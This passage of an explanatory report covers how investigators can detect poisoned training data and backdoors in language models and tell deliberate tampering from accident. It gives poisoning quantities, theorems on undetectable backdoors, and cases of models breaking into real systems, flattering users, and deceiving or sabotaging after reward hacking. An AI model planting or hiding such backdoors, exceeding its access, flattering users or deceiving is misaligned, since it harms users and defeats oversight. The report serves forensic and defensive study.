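Their hypothetical model has 5 trillion weights and learns from 20 tokens per weight, which makes a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. The attacker's share of it is

287.5 million / 100 trillion ≈ 0.0000029, or 0.00029%.

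With a filter that catches 99%, a tenth of that would be enough.

The result is an extrapolation, because the hypothetical model is almost 400 times larger than the largest model in Anthropic's experiment, which had 13 billion weights. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which worked on the same study, reports that the number of documents needed did not grow with the size of the model or dataset. This supports the extrapolation within the range tested. But the backdoor in Anthropic's published example only made the model produce gibberish, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents.

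The calculation also assumes that the filter never removes harmless text. If it removed 0.1% of that text, it would discard 100 billion harmless tokens.

An investigator can still use the discarded text to learn about the poisoned documents that the filter missed. In this example, the filter catches 249,750 poisoned documents and misses 250. A random sample of a million documents from the filtered corpus would have only about a 0.3% chance of including any of the 250. The discarded text is far smaller than the filtered corpus, and the poisoned documents in it probably resemble the ones that were missed. Developers should therefore keep the documents their filters reject, along with each document's source and date.

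### Data that look harmless

Some poisoned examples contain nothing that a reader would recognise as poisoned. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. In one example, a model learned to love cats from lists of numbers. Banerjee and Aarne also cite Phantom Transfer, an experiment in which a language model used as a filter failed to catch poisoned data even after being told how the attack worked and what behaviour to expect. They know of no technique that detects either kind of data.

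Finding nothing wrong when reading or rating the examples is therefore weak evidence that the data are clean. The investigator has to rely more on provenance records, which show who supplied each file, who changed it, and which model generated it. The generating model matters because subliminal learning works only when that model and the one being trained descend from the same base model. Data generated by the developer's own earlier models deserve particular attention, even when the subject is harmless.

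Retraining still works on such data, because the investigator can leave out a whole delivery without knowing what is wrong with it. If one of 16 deliveries is responsible, the investigator can identify it in four rounds of retraining by removing half of the remaining candidates each time. This search could fail if two deliveries could each produce the behaviour, because removing only one would change little.

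### Proving which data produced a model

All of this assumes that the developer hands over the data it really used. A developer who is under suspicion could supply a cleaned copy. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check. The developer gives a trusted verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether they belong together:

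1. The developer computes the random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of the examples, from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different order, so the developer can't easily swap in another dataset afterwards.
2. The verifier checks whether each checkpoint predicts the examples it has supposedly just learned from better than unseen text. Models memorise recent examples for a while, so a false list of examples tends to stand out.
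3. The verifier repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

For a model with 124 million weights, the first two checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. But Choi and colleagues acknowledged that their method could miss small amounts of added data and so couldn't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also didn't cover reinforcement learning, where the examples don't exist in advance.

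The third check is partial because a full rerun would cost as much as the original training, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out. It is also approximate, because reruns on ordinary systems don't give identical weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two training runs that differ only in such effects can produce meaningfully different models.

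One solution is to remove the differences. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, reproduced training exactly on three types of chip, for models of up to 117 million weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's own account of a far larger model, describes training software that fixes the order of calculation with little loss of speed, and gives debugging as a main benefit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a solvable engineering problem and mentions a reproducible system for reinforcement learning. The loss of output varies widely. In one setup for generating text, making results identical reduced output by about 61%, and later work cut that loss to 34%. If training were exactly reproducible, a verifier could repeat an interval and compare its hash with the original,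 and even a tiny difference would need an explanation.

The other solution is to tolerate small differences. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the gradients of honest runs differ across ten chips and treated anything larger as suspicious. The developer commits to its checkpoints before learning which training intervals the verifiers will rerun. The method caught every attack they tried, rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals, and added 14.3% computing overhead for a Qwen3 model. The method assumes that most verifiers are honest, and it can miss changes too small to show in the gradients.

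Random checks work best against widespread cheating. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give the chance of catching a developer who fabricated a share s of the intervals, when the verifier repeats k of them, as at least

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If 10% of the recorded training intervals are false, repeating 44 of them at random gives a 99% chance of finding a false one. If only one in 1,000 is false, the chance is about 4%. Nguyen and colleagues tested their system only on models with up to 500,000 weights, but these probabilities don't depend on model size. An investigator who has already found the interval in which the behaviour appeared can repeat that one first.

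Developers have to save the necessary records during training. Banerjee and Aarne list the weights, gradients, random seeds and examples at every step, and concede that storing all of this would be a major burden. The seeds and an ordered list of the examples take much less space. At eight bytes per document, a list covering 100 trillion tokens, or about 87 billion documents, would take about 700 gigabytes, while a single checkpoint of a model with 5 trillion weights takes about 10 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

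A valid proof doesn't show that the data were safe. If an insider poisoned the dataset before the developer computed its hash, every check will pass because the model did learn from that dataset. The proof still prevents the developer from giving investigators a cleaned copy to search.

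## What mathematical results say about detecting a planted behaviour

Theorists have studied whether an investigator who has the suspect model but no trustworthy training records could detect a planted behaviour by examining the model thoroughly enough. The answer depends on what the investigator can see, how the change got into the model, and whether the investigator already has an input that might be a trigger.

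### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof covers different models depending on the examiner's access:

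| What the examiner has | Models the proof covers |
|---|---|
| Only the ability to send inputs and read outputs | Any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories |
| The full weights and the training data | Two types of network with one hidden layer, whose first layer consists of random numbers |

Someone who reads the weights might be able to see the first kind of backdoor, because the proof doesn't require the attacker to hide it there. But even they couldn't efficiently find an input that triggers it.

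An agent's language model is far more complex than the networks in the second row. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that a later extension to language models depends on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger kind of white-box undetectability, which holds however much computing power the examiner has, but only for certain networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for modern networks that survived every weight-based defence in its experiments. The paper gives a formal proof only for an idealised setting, because nobody has a mathematical description of how a trained network's weights are distributed.

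### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers an easier task, in which the defender is given a particular input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. This is closer to an investigator's position, since the investigator has the transcript of the incident.

They treat a model as a function that answers 0 or 1 to each input, for example 0 for refusing to send a file and 1 for sending it. Both players know which class of functions the model belongs to. The game has five steps:

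1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how likely each input is and picks an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger, using those likelihoods.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender also gets a complete description of the function and can test it on further random inputs.
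5. The defender answers "clean" or "backdoored", and wins if the answer is right.

Guessing wins half the time. A class is defendable if some method wins much more often than that against every attacker.

For example, suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and the class contains the million functions that return 1 for exactly one input and 0 for all the others. Suppose also that f returns 1 only for input 7, and the randomly chosen trigger is input 500,000. The attacker needs a function that returns 1 for input 500,000, and the class contains only one. The defender can therefore answer "backdoored" whenever the function returns 1 for the trigger. The defender is wrong only if the trigger is input 7, which has a one-in-a-million chance.

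The defence would fail if the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger. The attacker could then start with the function that answers 1 to the trigger and replace it with one that answers 1 somewhere else. Either way, the defender would almost always see a function that answers 0 to the input, and could only guess. Christiano and colleagues therefore require the attacker to choose f first and to work with a random trigger. A real saboteur doesn't face these restrictions, so the positive results don't guarantee that an investigator will succeed.

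### Why simple classes are easier to defend

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how freely the functions in a class can fit arbitrary answers. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. In the example, any single input can receive 0 or 1. Two inputs can receive 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, but never 1 and 1, so the VC dimension is 1. If the class contained every possible function on the million inputs, the VC dimension would be a million. An attacker could then change the answer to the trigger alone without making the function look unusual.

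With unlimited computing power, the defender can use the following method:

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs and record the suspect function's answers to them.
2. Use only these answers to predict the answer to the input in question. A known prediction method does this with an error rate of at most d/m, where d is the VC dimension.
3. Repeat with fresh random inputs many times, and take the majority prediction.
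4. Answer "backdoored" if the majority differs from what the function really answers.

The samples must be small enough that most of them contain none of the inputs the attacker changed. Setting m to about 1/(5ε) achieves this, and the chance that the defender loses is then at most about

3d/m ≈ 15 × d × ε.

If d is 10 and the attacker changed one input in 100,000, the defender loses at most 0.15% of games. If the attacker changed one in 1,000, the limit rises to 15%. Christiano and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this limit by more than a constant factor, so a class is reliably defendable only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

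Rare triggers are therefore easier to recognise in this game, although they are harder to find in ordinary testing. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights. If the VC dimension were a billion, the formula would guarantee better results than guessing only when the change affected fewer than one input in 30 billion. A secret phrase could easily be that rare, but the prediction method takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large model.

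### When computing power is limited

A defender with realistic computing power can still win if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning a fast algorithm can produce a nearly correct copy of any function in the class from random examples. The defender uses that algorithm to make the predictions in step 2.

Detection doesn't always require learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 random bits, each question asks about one bit, and the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. Each question halves the number of inputs that continue, so a leaf 30 questions down receives one input in 2^30. The tree has at most 1,000 leaves that deep, so a random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching any of them.

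An attacker who may change only one input in 2^60 has to put the trigger at least 30 questions deep in either the original or the backdoored tree. If it were shallower in both, too many other inputs would follow the same paths and change too. The trigger is random, so it is very unlikely to be that deep in the original. The defender can therefore follow the suspect input down the tree once and answer "backdoored" if the path has 30 questions or more.

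Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer. They hope for similar defences in other classes, but they also give a warning example, a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, written so that every part is regularly active on ordinary inputs. An examiner looking for a part that is almost never active would find none.

The negative result concerns polynomial-size circuits, a very broad class that includes essentially any program that runs in reasonable time. Secure obfuscation means rewriting a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. If this is possible, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every attacker in this class, even when the attacker changes the answer to just one input and the defender is given that input and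 the whole program. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a program obfuscated in this way, but that a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense.

### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

Someone who can only poison training data has less power than the attacker in this game, who can choose any function in the class. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. In ordinary poisoning, the model learns this rule from examples, some with the trigger and the harmful answer and others with neither. Because this training produces a model that recognises new triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples could repeat it and get a model that recognises them too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the poisoning fails.

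Kaneko tested this with two rules on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. The first rule depended on the number at a single secret position, and the second on a secret combination of all 16. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied the first rule correctly to 86–94% of new inputs, and the defender's models to 85–93%. Both did no better than chance on the second rule, getting about half the inputs right.

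This is encouraging, but the defender needs many examples of the trigger, and an investigator may have only one incident. Kaneko tried to generate the missing examples with an existing trigger inversion method. Each trigger consisted of one or more pieces of text, all of which had to be present. With one or two pieces, the generated examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can influence the model only through the labels. Every known cryptographic backdoor enters by another route, such as the weights or the random numbers used in training. An investigator therefore has less reason to expect a recoverable trigger from an insider who could edit the weights than from a suspect who could only publish text on the web.

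### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) propose another approach, which is to remove a planted behaviour without having to detect it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They start from a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 1,000, which means keeping only the last three digits, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. A user who wants 200 + 300 can avoid asking for it directly. The user picks a random number, say 570, and asks three other questions:

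200 + 570 = 770
300 − 570 = −270, which is 730 modulo 1,000
770 + 730 = 1,500, which is 500 modulo 1,000.

All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85^3). Repeating this with 101 different random numbers and taking the most common result gives the right answer about 99% of the time. An attacker's corrupting the answer to 200 + 300 would make almost no difference, because that question can come up in at most two of the 101 rounds (when the random number is 0 or 300).

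Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to models whose correct answers lie close to a straight-line formula. To get a safe answer for one input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through that input and uses the two answers to calculate what the answer at the input should be. The defender repeats this and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers have little effect. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, but small errors in the model's answers can grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables. Goldwasser and colleagues also give similar methods for polynomials and for a class that includes shallow decision trees.

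All these methods have two requirements:

- The model must be accurate on average. The defender can check this cheaply with a random sample of correct answers.
- The correct answers must follow a simple pattern of a known kind, and the defender must know how the inputs are distributed. The defender usually has to assume this. If the correct answers follow no pattern, removing a backdoor takes about as much data as training a new model.

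Most of what an agent does fails the second requirement. For example, nobody knows a simple formula for the right reply to an email, or a way to reconstruct that reply from replies to other, randomly chosen emails. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

Even where the method works, it gives an investigator no evidence of tampering, because it is designed to produce essentially the same output whether or not the model had a backdoor. It could still protect users during an investigation, as long as the operator keeps a copy of the original model.

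### What a clean test result is worth

The undetectability theorems show that, in the worst case, a sufficiently skilled attacker can hide a backdoor in certain models. Most saboteurs probably lack the skill to build a cryptographic backdoor, and simpler changes are often enough for their purpose. The person who altered Amazon Q, for example, put a readable instruction in a public repository, and the code that should have run it contained a syntax error. Testing a suspect model is therefore worthwhile, even though no test can be complete.

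A clean result should lower an investigator's suspicion, but by how much depends on what the test can't detect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody planted a backdoor, and a test finds 90% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

Now suppose that the test can never find one in five planted backdoors, but still finds 90% of the others. It then misses 28% of all backdoors, and a clean result leaves a 3% chance that a backdoor is present. Finding every detectable backdoor would lower this only to 2.2%, and repeating the test wouldn't reveal the undetectable ones. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real share of undetectable backdoors, so an investigator can't calculate how much doubt remains.

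### Evidence that the model cannot supply

Records of how a model was made can reveal changes that no examination of the finished weights would find. In the white-box result of 2022, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that proof of correct training would not expose this unless it also covered where those numbers came from. The client could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that they were properly random, or several servers could generate them together, if at least one server is honest. An investigator should therefore ask who chose the random seed and how, as well as which data and code the developer used. Choi and colleagues' method, which computes the seed from a hash of the dataset, would leave an attacker much less freedom.

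The same is true of the obfuscated program that defeats every efficient defender. Christiano and colleagues note that anyone with the secret key the attacker used to build the program could easily detect the trigger. They suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might be enough to find a trigger hidden in the finished model. A theorem in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) gives some support to the idea that the data would help. Under certain conditions, someone who holds the training set can either train a classifier that resists the backdoor or recognise that the set is corrupted. One condition is that they can calculate the worst effect any possible trigger could have, which is unrealistic for a language model.

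Verified training works best when the client specifies the algorithm and the data, and the other company only provides computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the client also relies on that company's expertise. A business that runs an agent on another company's model is usually in this position. The model's developer chose the data, the code and the random numbers, so even a perfect record of the training would only prove that the developer followed its own plan.

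## Telling a deliberate alteration from an accident

A developer can plan a change without planning the harm that follows from it. Before investigators call something a deliberate alteration, they have to establish three things:

1. Something changed. Hashes, change logs and comparisons with a reference version can show this.
2. The change caused the harm. The evidence comes from replaying the task with one part replaced, or from retraining without the suspected data.
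3. Whoever made or ordered the change intended the harm. The evidence is mostly about people: what they knew, what they wrote to each other and how they went about the change.

Investigators can easily mistake proof that somebody altered a constraint for proof that the alteration caused the harm and that the person meant it to. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that somebody altered a filter, 90% sure that the alteration caused the harm if it happened, and 50% sure that the person meant it to if both are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 43%.

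Researchers who study backdoors in ordinary software also treat intent as a separate question. Zdziarski's *Backdoor* (2016) counts a mechanism as a backdoor only if it meets all three tests of intent, consent and access. Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* distinguishes intentional backdoors, accidental vulnerabilities and deniable backdoors, whose makers can plausibly call them mistakes. It suggests reading the version history or comparing releases to show that a developer knew about a backdoor, but it leaves many questions of intent aside as social or political. These methods work less well for a trained model, because a developer can know every line of the training code and still not know what the model learned.

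Intent has degrees too. A person may want the harm, expect it as a side effect, suspect it and go ahead anyway, or never think of it. Only wanting the harm clearly fits the definition of a deliberate alteration, though an employer or a court may care about the other three.

### How training produces harm that nobody planned

Emergent misalignment is the best-known way for harmful behaviour to arise by accident. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 and published their work in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in that study. When the researchers presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. An investigator who finds flawed code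 in the training data therefore also needs to read the text around it.

The rates depend heavily on which questions the researchers ask. In the persona study's experiments, fine-tuning led to misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When the researchers removed a pattern from the activations throughout training, the rate fell to zero. Adding the pattern to a model without that training raised its rate to up to 45.4%. The pattern existed before the fine-tuning, so an investigator who finds something like it in a suspect model should check the reference version for it before concluding that somebody planted it.

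Emergent misalignment is not yet a reliable explanation for any particular incident. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says its cause is contested and cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but uneven across questions. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers traced much of the apparent improvement to differences in answer length. A developer who blames emergent misalignment should therefore show that the same training, without the alleged tampering, produces the same harm.

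Reward hacking can have similar effects. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers gave a pre-trained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that learning to cheat this way can lead models to deceive and sabotage, and that strict instructions not to cheat made this worse. An investigator could reasonably take such instructions as evidence that the developer meant well, but they might still have contributed to the harm.

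### Four break-ins at Anthropic

Anthropic has examined four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models' usual safeguards against hacking were off, as was reportedly also the case in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic did not report any tampering.

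To study the causes, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The configuration error was therefore a necessary cause of the break-ins, but the models' recklessness was another.

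Anthropic first said that the models attacked because they believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew this claim because the claim relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It also searched its training for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Even a developer with access to all its records can fail to explain a model's behaviour, so an investigator who has ruled out every known kind of accident still hasn't shown that somebody caused the harm on purpose.

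In simulations with models from six developers, Anthropic (2026) separated cases in which a user asked for the harm from cases in which the model pursued an aim of its own. Both can happen without anyone tampering with the model. A model's written statement that it wants to cause harm is evidence about the model, but investigators still have to find out whether a person gave it that aim.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

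An OpenAI update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users is an unusually well-documented accident. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the ratings probably increased the flattery because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

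None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery. The model's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called the launch the wrong decision.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
| 27 April, late evening | It edits the system prompt to reduce the harm |
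| 28 April | It starts to restore the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 2 May | It publishes its explanation |

The model certainly changed, and the release and rollback make it very likely that the update caused the flattery. The evidence for which part of the update was responsible is weaker, because the rollback removed all the changes together and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the new reward signal, which would have been a direct test.

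Nothing in the account suggests that anyone wanted the harm, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged flattery. The account comes from the company responsible, but it is more credible because it includes embarrassing facts, such as the testers' doubts. Launching despite those doubts may have been careless, but that would not make it sabotage.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

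DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a much harder case. The security firm CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. These subjects were irrelevant to the programming task, so the result looks like a backdoor that harms particular groups.

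CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 different wordings of the system prompt, such as one about a financial institution based in Tibet. It sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model rated the security of the code, and was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person had also rated. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

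The Washington Post had already reported some of the figures in September 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* summarises its report. The second and fourth rows of the table come from that coverage, and the rest from CrowdStrike's own report.

| Subject mentioned in the prompt | Insecure code | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | No figure |
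| Industrial control system | 22.8% | No figure |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | No figure |
| Industrial control system for Islamic State | 42.1% | 61% for this group |
| Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China | Significantly higher, no figure | 45% |

CrowdStrike emphasises the rise from 19% to 27.2%, but each wording received only 250 answers. If both percentages come from samples of that size, they represent about 48 and 68 insecure programs. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for that difference, so if 120 wordings were compared with the baseline, chance alone could produce about five differences that large. CrowdStrike says several wordings had statistically significant effects, but doesn't give the counts or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

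Part of the increase may also be unrelated to Tibet. If the September figures come from the same tests, mentioning an industrial control system raised the rate to 22.8%, and adding Tibet raised it by another 4.4 percentage points. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

The figure for Islamic State is harder to attribute to chance, even though refusals left only about 100 answers to rate. But it's weak evidence of a plot against China's political opponents, since Western models also refuse terrorism-related requests. The pattern would fit a model that does worse work for any group it has learned to classify as bad.

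### Why CrowdStrike doubts a deliberate backdoor

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. The model could then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, which could have made its code worse. CrowdStrike suggests this might be a case of emergent misalignment.

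*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) offers some indirect support for the first step. It found that Chinese and non-Chinese models differed most clearly on ideological subjects. The second step, from political training to insecure code, remains untested. An experimenter could test it by giving a comparable model similar political training, with no code in it, and comparing the security of the model's programs before and after. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* mentions another possibility, that there is less good training code from regions such as Tibet.

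The flaws also look more like poor work than sabotage. When writing code for a financial institution in Tibet, the model put secret values directly into it and produced invalid PHP, although a saboteur would presumably want the program to run. A website it built for Uyghurs had no working login system and left its administration page open to anyone. A website for a football fan club, which CrowdStrike used as a comparison, had milder flaws.

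However, the modest size of the effect doesn't clear DeepSeek. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario of a poisoned coding agent, the attackers keep the rate of flaws within the normal range so that nobody notices. A skilled attacker might therefore produce figures like these on purpose.

For some requests about Falun Gong, the model wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike concluded that this behaviour must be in the weights. It's quite plausible that DeepSeek trained the model to refuse, because Chinese law restricts political content. But that wouldn't show that DeepSeek also intended the model to answer such requests with dangerous code.

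### How others read the DeepSeek result

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, confused these two behaviours. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) says that the model added vulnerabilities only after it had finished reasoning, and takes this as evidence of inherent bias rather than poor training data. CrowdStrike reported a change in behaviour after reasoning only for refusals, so its findings don't support this argument.

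Uren (2025) objects in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that CrowdStrike may have picked out its most extreme results, since it gave a rate for only one very specific scenario. He still considers the result concerning. He also quotes Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use "any tool at its disposal" against US security. Uren thinks the technical evidence doesn't entirely justify LaHood's conclusion, and he's right, because CrowdStrike presented no evidence about anyone's orders or aims. DeepSeek had not replied to the Washington Post by the time of the September coverage.

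*Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a test could be improved. The study examined 30.7 million programs from seven models that had been told to adopt various genders, nationalities and occupations. At first, nationality appeared to matter most in 12 of 14 comparisons. The researchers then shuffled the results within each task 1,000 times to see how much variation chance would produce. After this correction, the typical effect of nationality was no larger than chance. They didn't test DeepSeek or measure security, but the same shuffling would show whether the effect of CrowdStrike's sensitive words is larger than chance.

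*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) examined the security of code that an OpenAI model and a Google model wrote for users described in different ways. A scanner found 34 to 71 security problems in the OpenAI model's code, depending on the description, and 48 with no description. The study found no systematic pattern in either model, so a twofold gap between two hand-picked descriptions isn't enough to show bias.

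### Signs of design

Some facts make intent more likely, but each also has innocent explanations. An investigator can often judge whether intent or an innocent explanation is more likely by checking how common the same fact is when nothing is wrong.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour helps or harms only one party | The training data say more, or worse things, about that party | Run the same test with similar parties |
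| Somebody concealed the change | Ordinary business secrecy or poor documentation | See how the same people recorded other changes |
| The change bypassed review | An emergency, or a rule that staff often ignore | Count the harmless changes that also bypassed it |
| The change came just before the harm, or at an odd hour | Frequent releases, or staff in another time zone | List every change from the same period |
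| Somebody benefited | Most commercial changes benefit the company | Find out whether the person expected the benefit |
| The harm happened repeatedly | One fault that nobody had fixed | Ask whether each occurrence needed a new decision |
| The training data contain matching examples | Material collected from the web or for a security course | Trace who added the examples, when and why |

The GPT-4o update would have raised suspicion on several of these counts. A model that users enjoy can benefit its developer, and OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts and admitted that its release notes said too little about the changes. It also didn't announce the update proactively because, it says, it expected the update to be fairly subtle. Benefit alone is an especially weak sign, but it deserves more attention when it is narrow and personal, as when an edit made Grok ignore sources critical of Elon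 Musk.

Selectivity is more informative if the investigator has tested alternatives. In scripted conversations, Lamerton and Roger's model encouraged extreme acts for one politician but not for others, which is hard to explain as a general weakness. Training on one-sided news could also make a model treat one politician differently, but would be less likely to produce the same specific act whenever the same conditions are met.

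Repeated incidents often suggest a common cause rather than a plan. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. A configuration error affecting several exercises would produce this pattern, which might look suspicious in isolation.

Concealment that took extra work, like the copied commit message in the Amazon Q case, is harder to explain innocently than sparse notes, which may result from haste. But a careful saboteur can choose a change that looks like a common mistake, which is the purpose of a deniable backdoor. Thomas and Francillon note that manufacturers often describe backdoors in their products as leftover debugging tools. A possible innocent explanation therefore isn't enough to clear a suspect, and an investigator should check whether it predicts the details of the case.

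Training examples that pair the trigger with the harmful response are among the strongest evidence of deliberate alteration. If DeepSeek's training data paired the word "Tibet" with deliberately flawed programs, CrowdStrike's innocent explanation would be much less convincing. Finding only hostile text about Tibet would fit that explanation.

### Weighing the signs together

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine several pieces of uncertain evidence. The investigator starts with the odds of a deliberate alteration before seeing the evidence, then multiplies them by a ratio for each item:

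ratio = chance of seeing this item if the alteration was deliberate / chance of seeing it if the harm was an accident.

A ratio of 5 means the item is five times as likely in a deliberate case as in an accidental one. A ratio below 1 counts against intent. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose the odds before the evidence are 1 to 9, or a 10% chance. The investigator has three items:

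- The deployment log shows that the change bypassed review (ratio 5).
- A manager's report says that the change bypassed review (ratio 4).
- The author described the change openly and accurately in the commit message (ratio 0.5).

The new odds are

1/9 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 10/9.

Odds of 10 to 9 correspond to a probability of 10/19, or about 53%.

The investigator then learns that the manager had simply read the deployment log. The first two items are really one piece of evidence, so they should count once, at 5:

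1/9 × 5 × 0.5 = 2.5/9.

The probability is now 2.5/11.5, or about 22%. A deliberate alteration has gone from slightly more likely than not to fairly unlikely, although the facts about the change itself are the same. This error can also easily occur when several news stories repeat one company statement or several tests use the same faulty reference version.

Investigators should also be careful with ratios when pieces of evidence come from different sources but have a common explanation. For example, an engineer repairing an urgent fault may both work at night and skip review. Once the investigator has accounted for the change happening at night, the missing review adds less evidence. The second ratio should therefore compare how likely a missing review is if the alteration was deliberate with how likely it is if it was accidental, given that the change happened at night.

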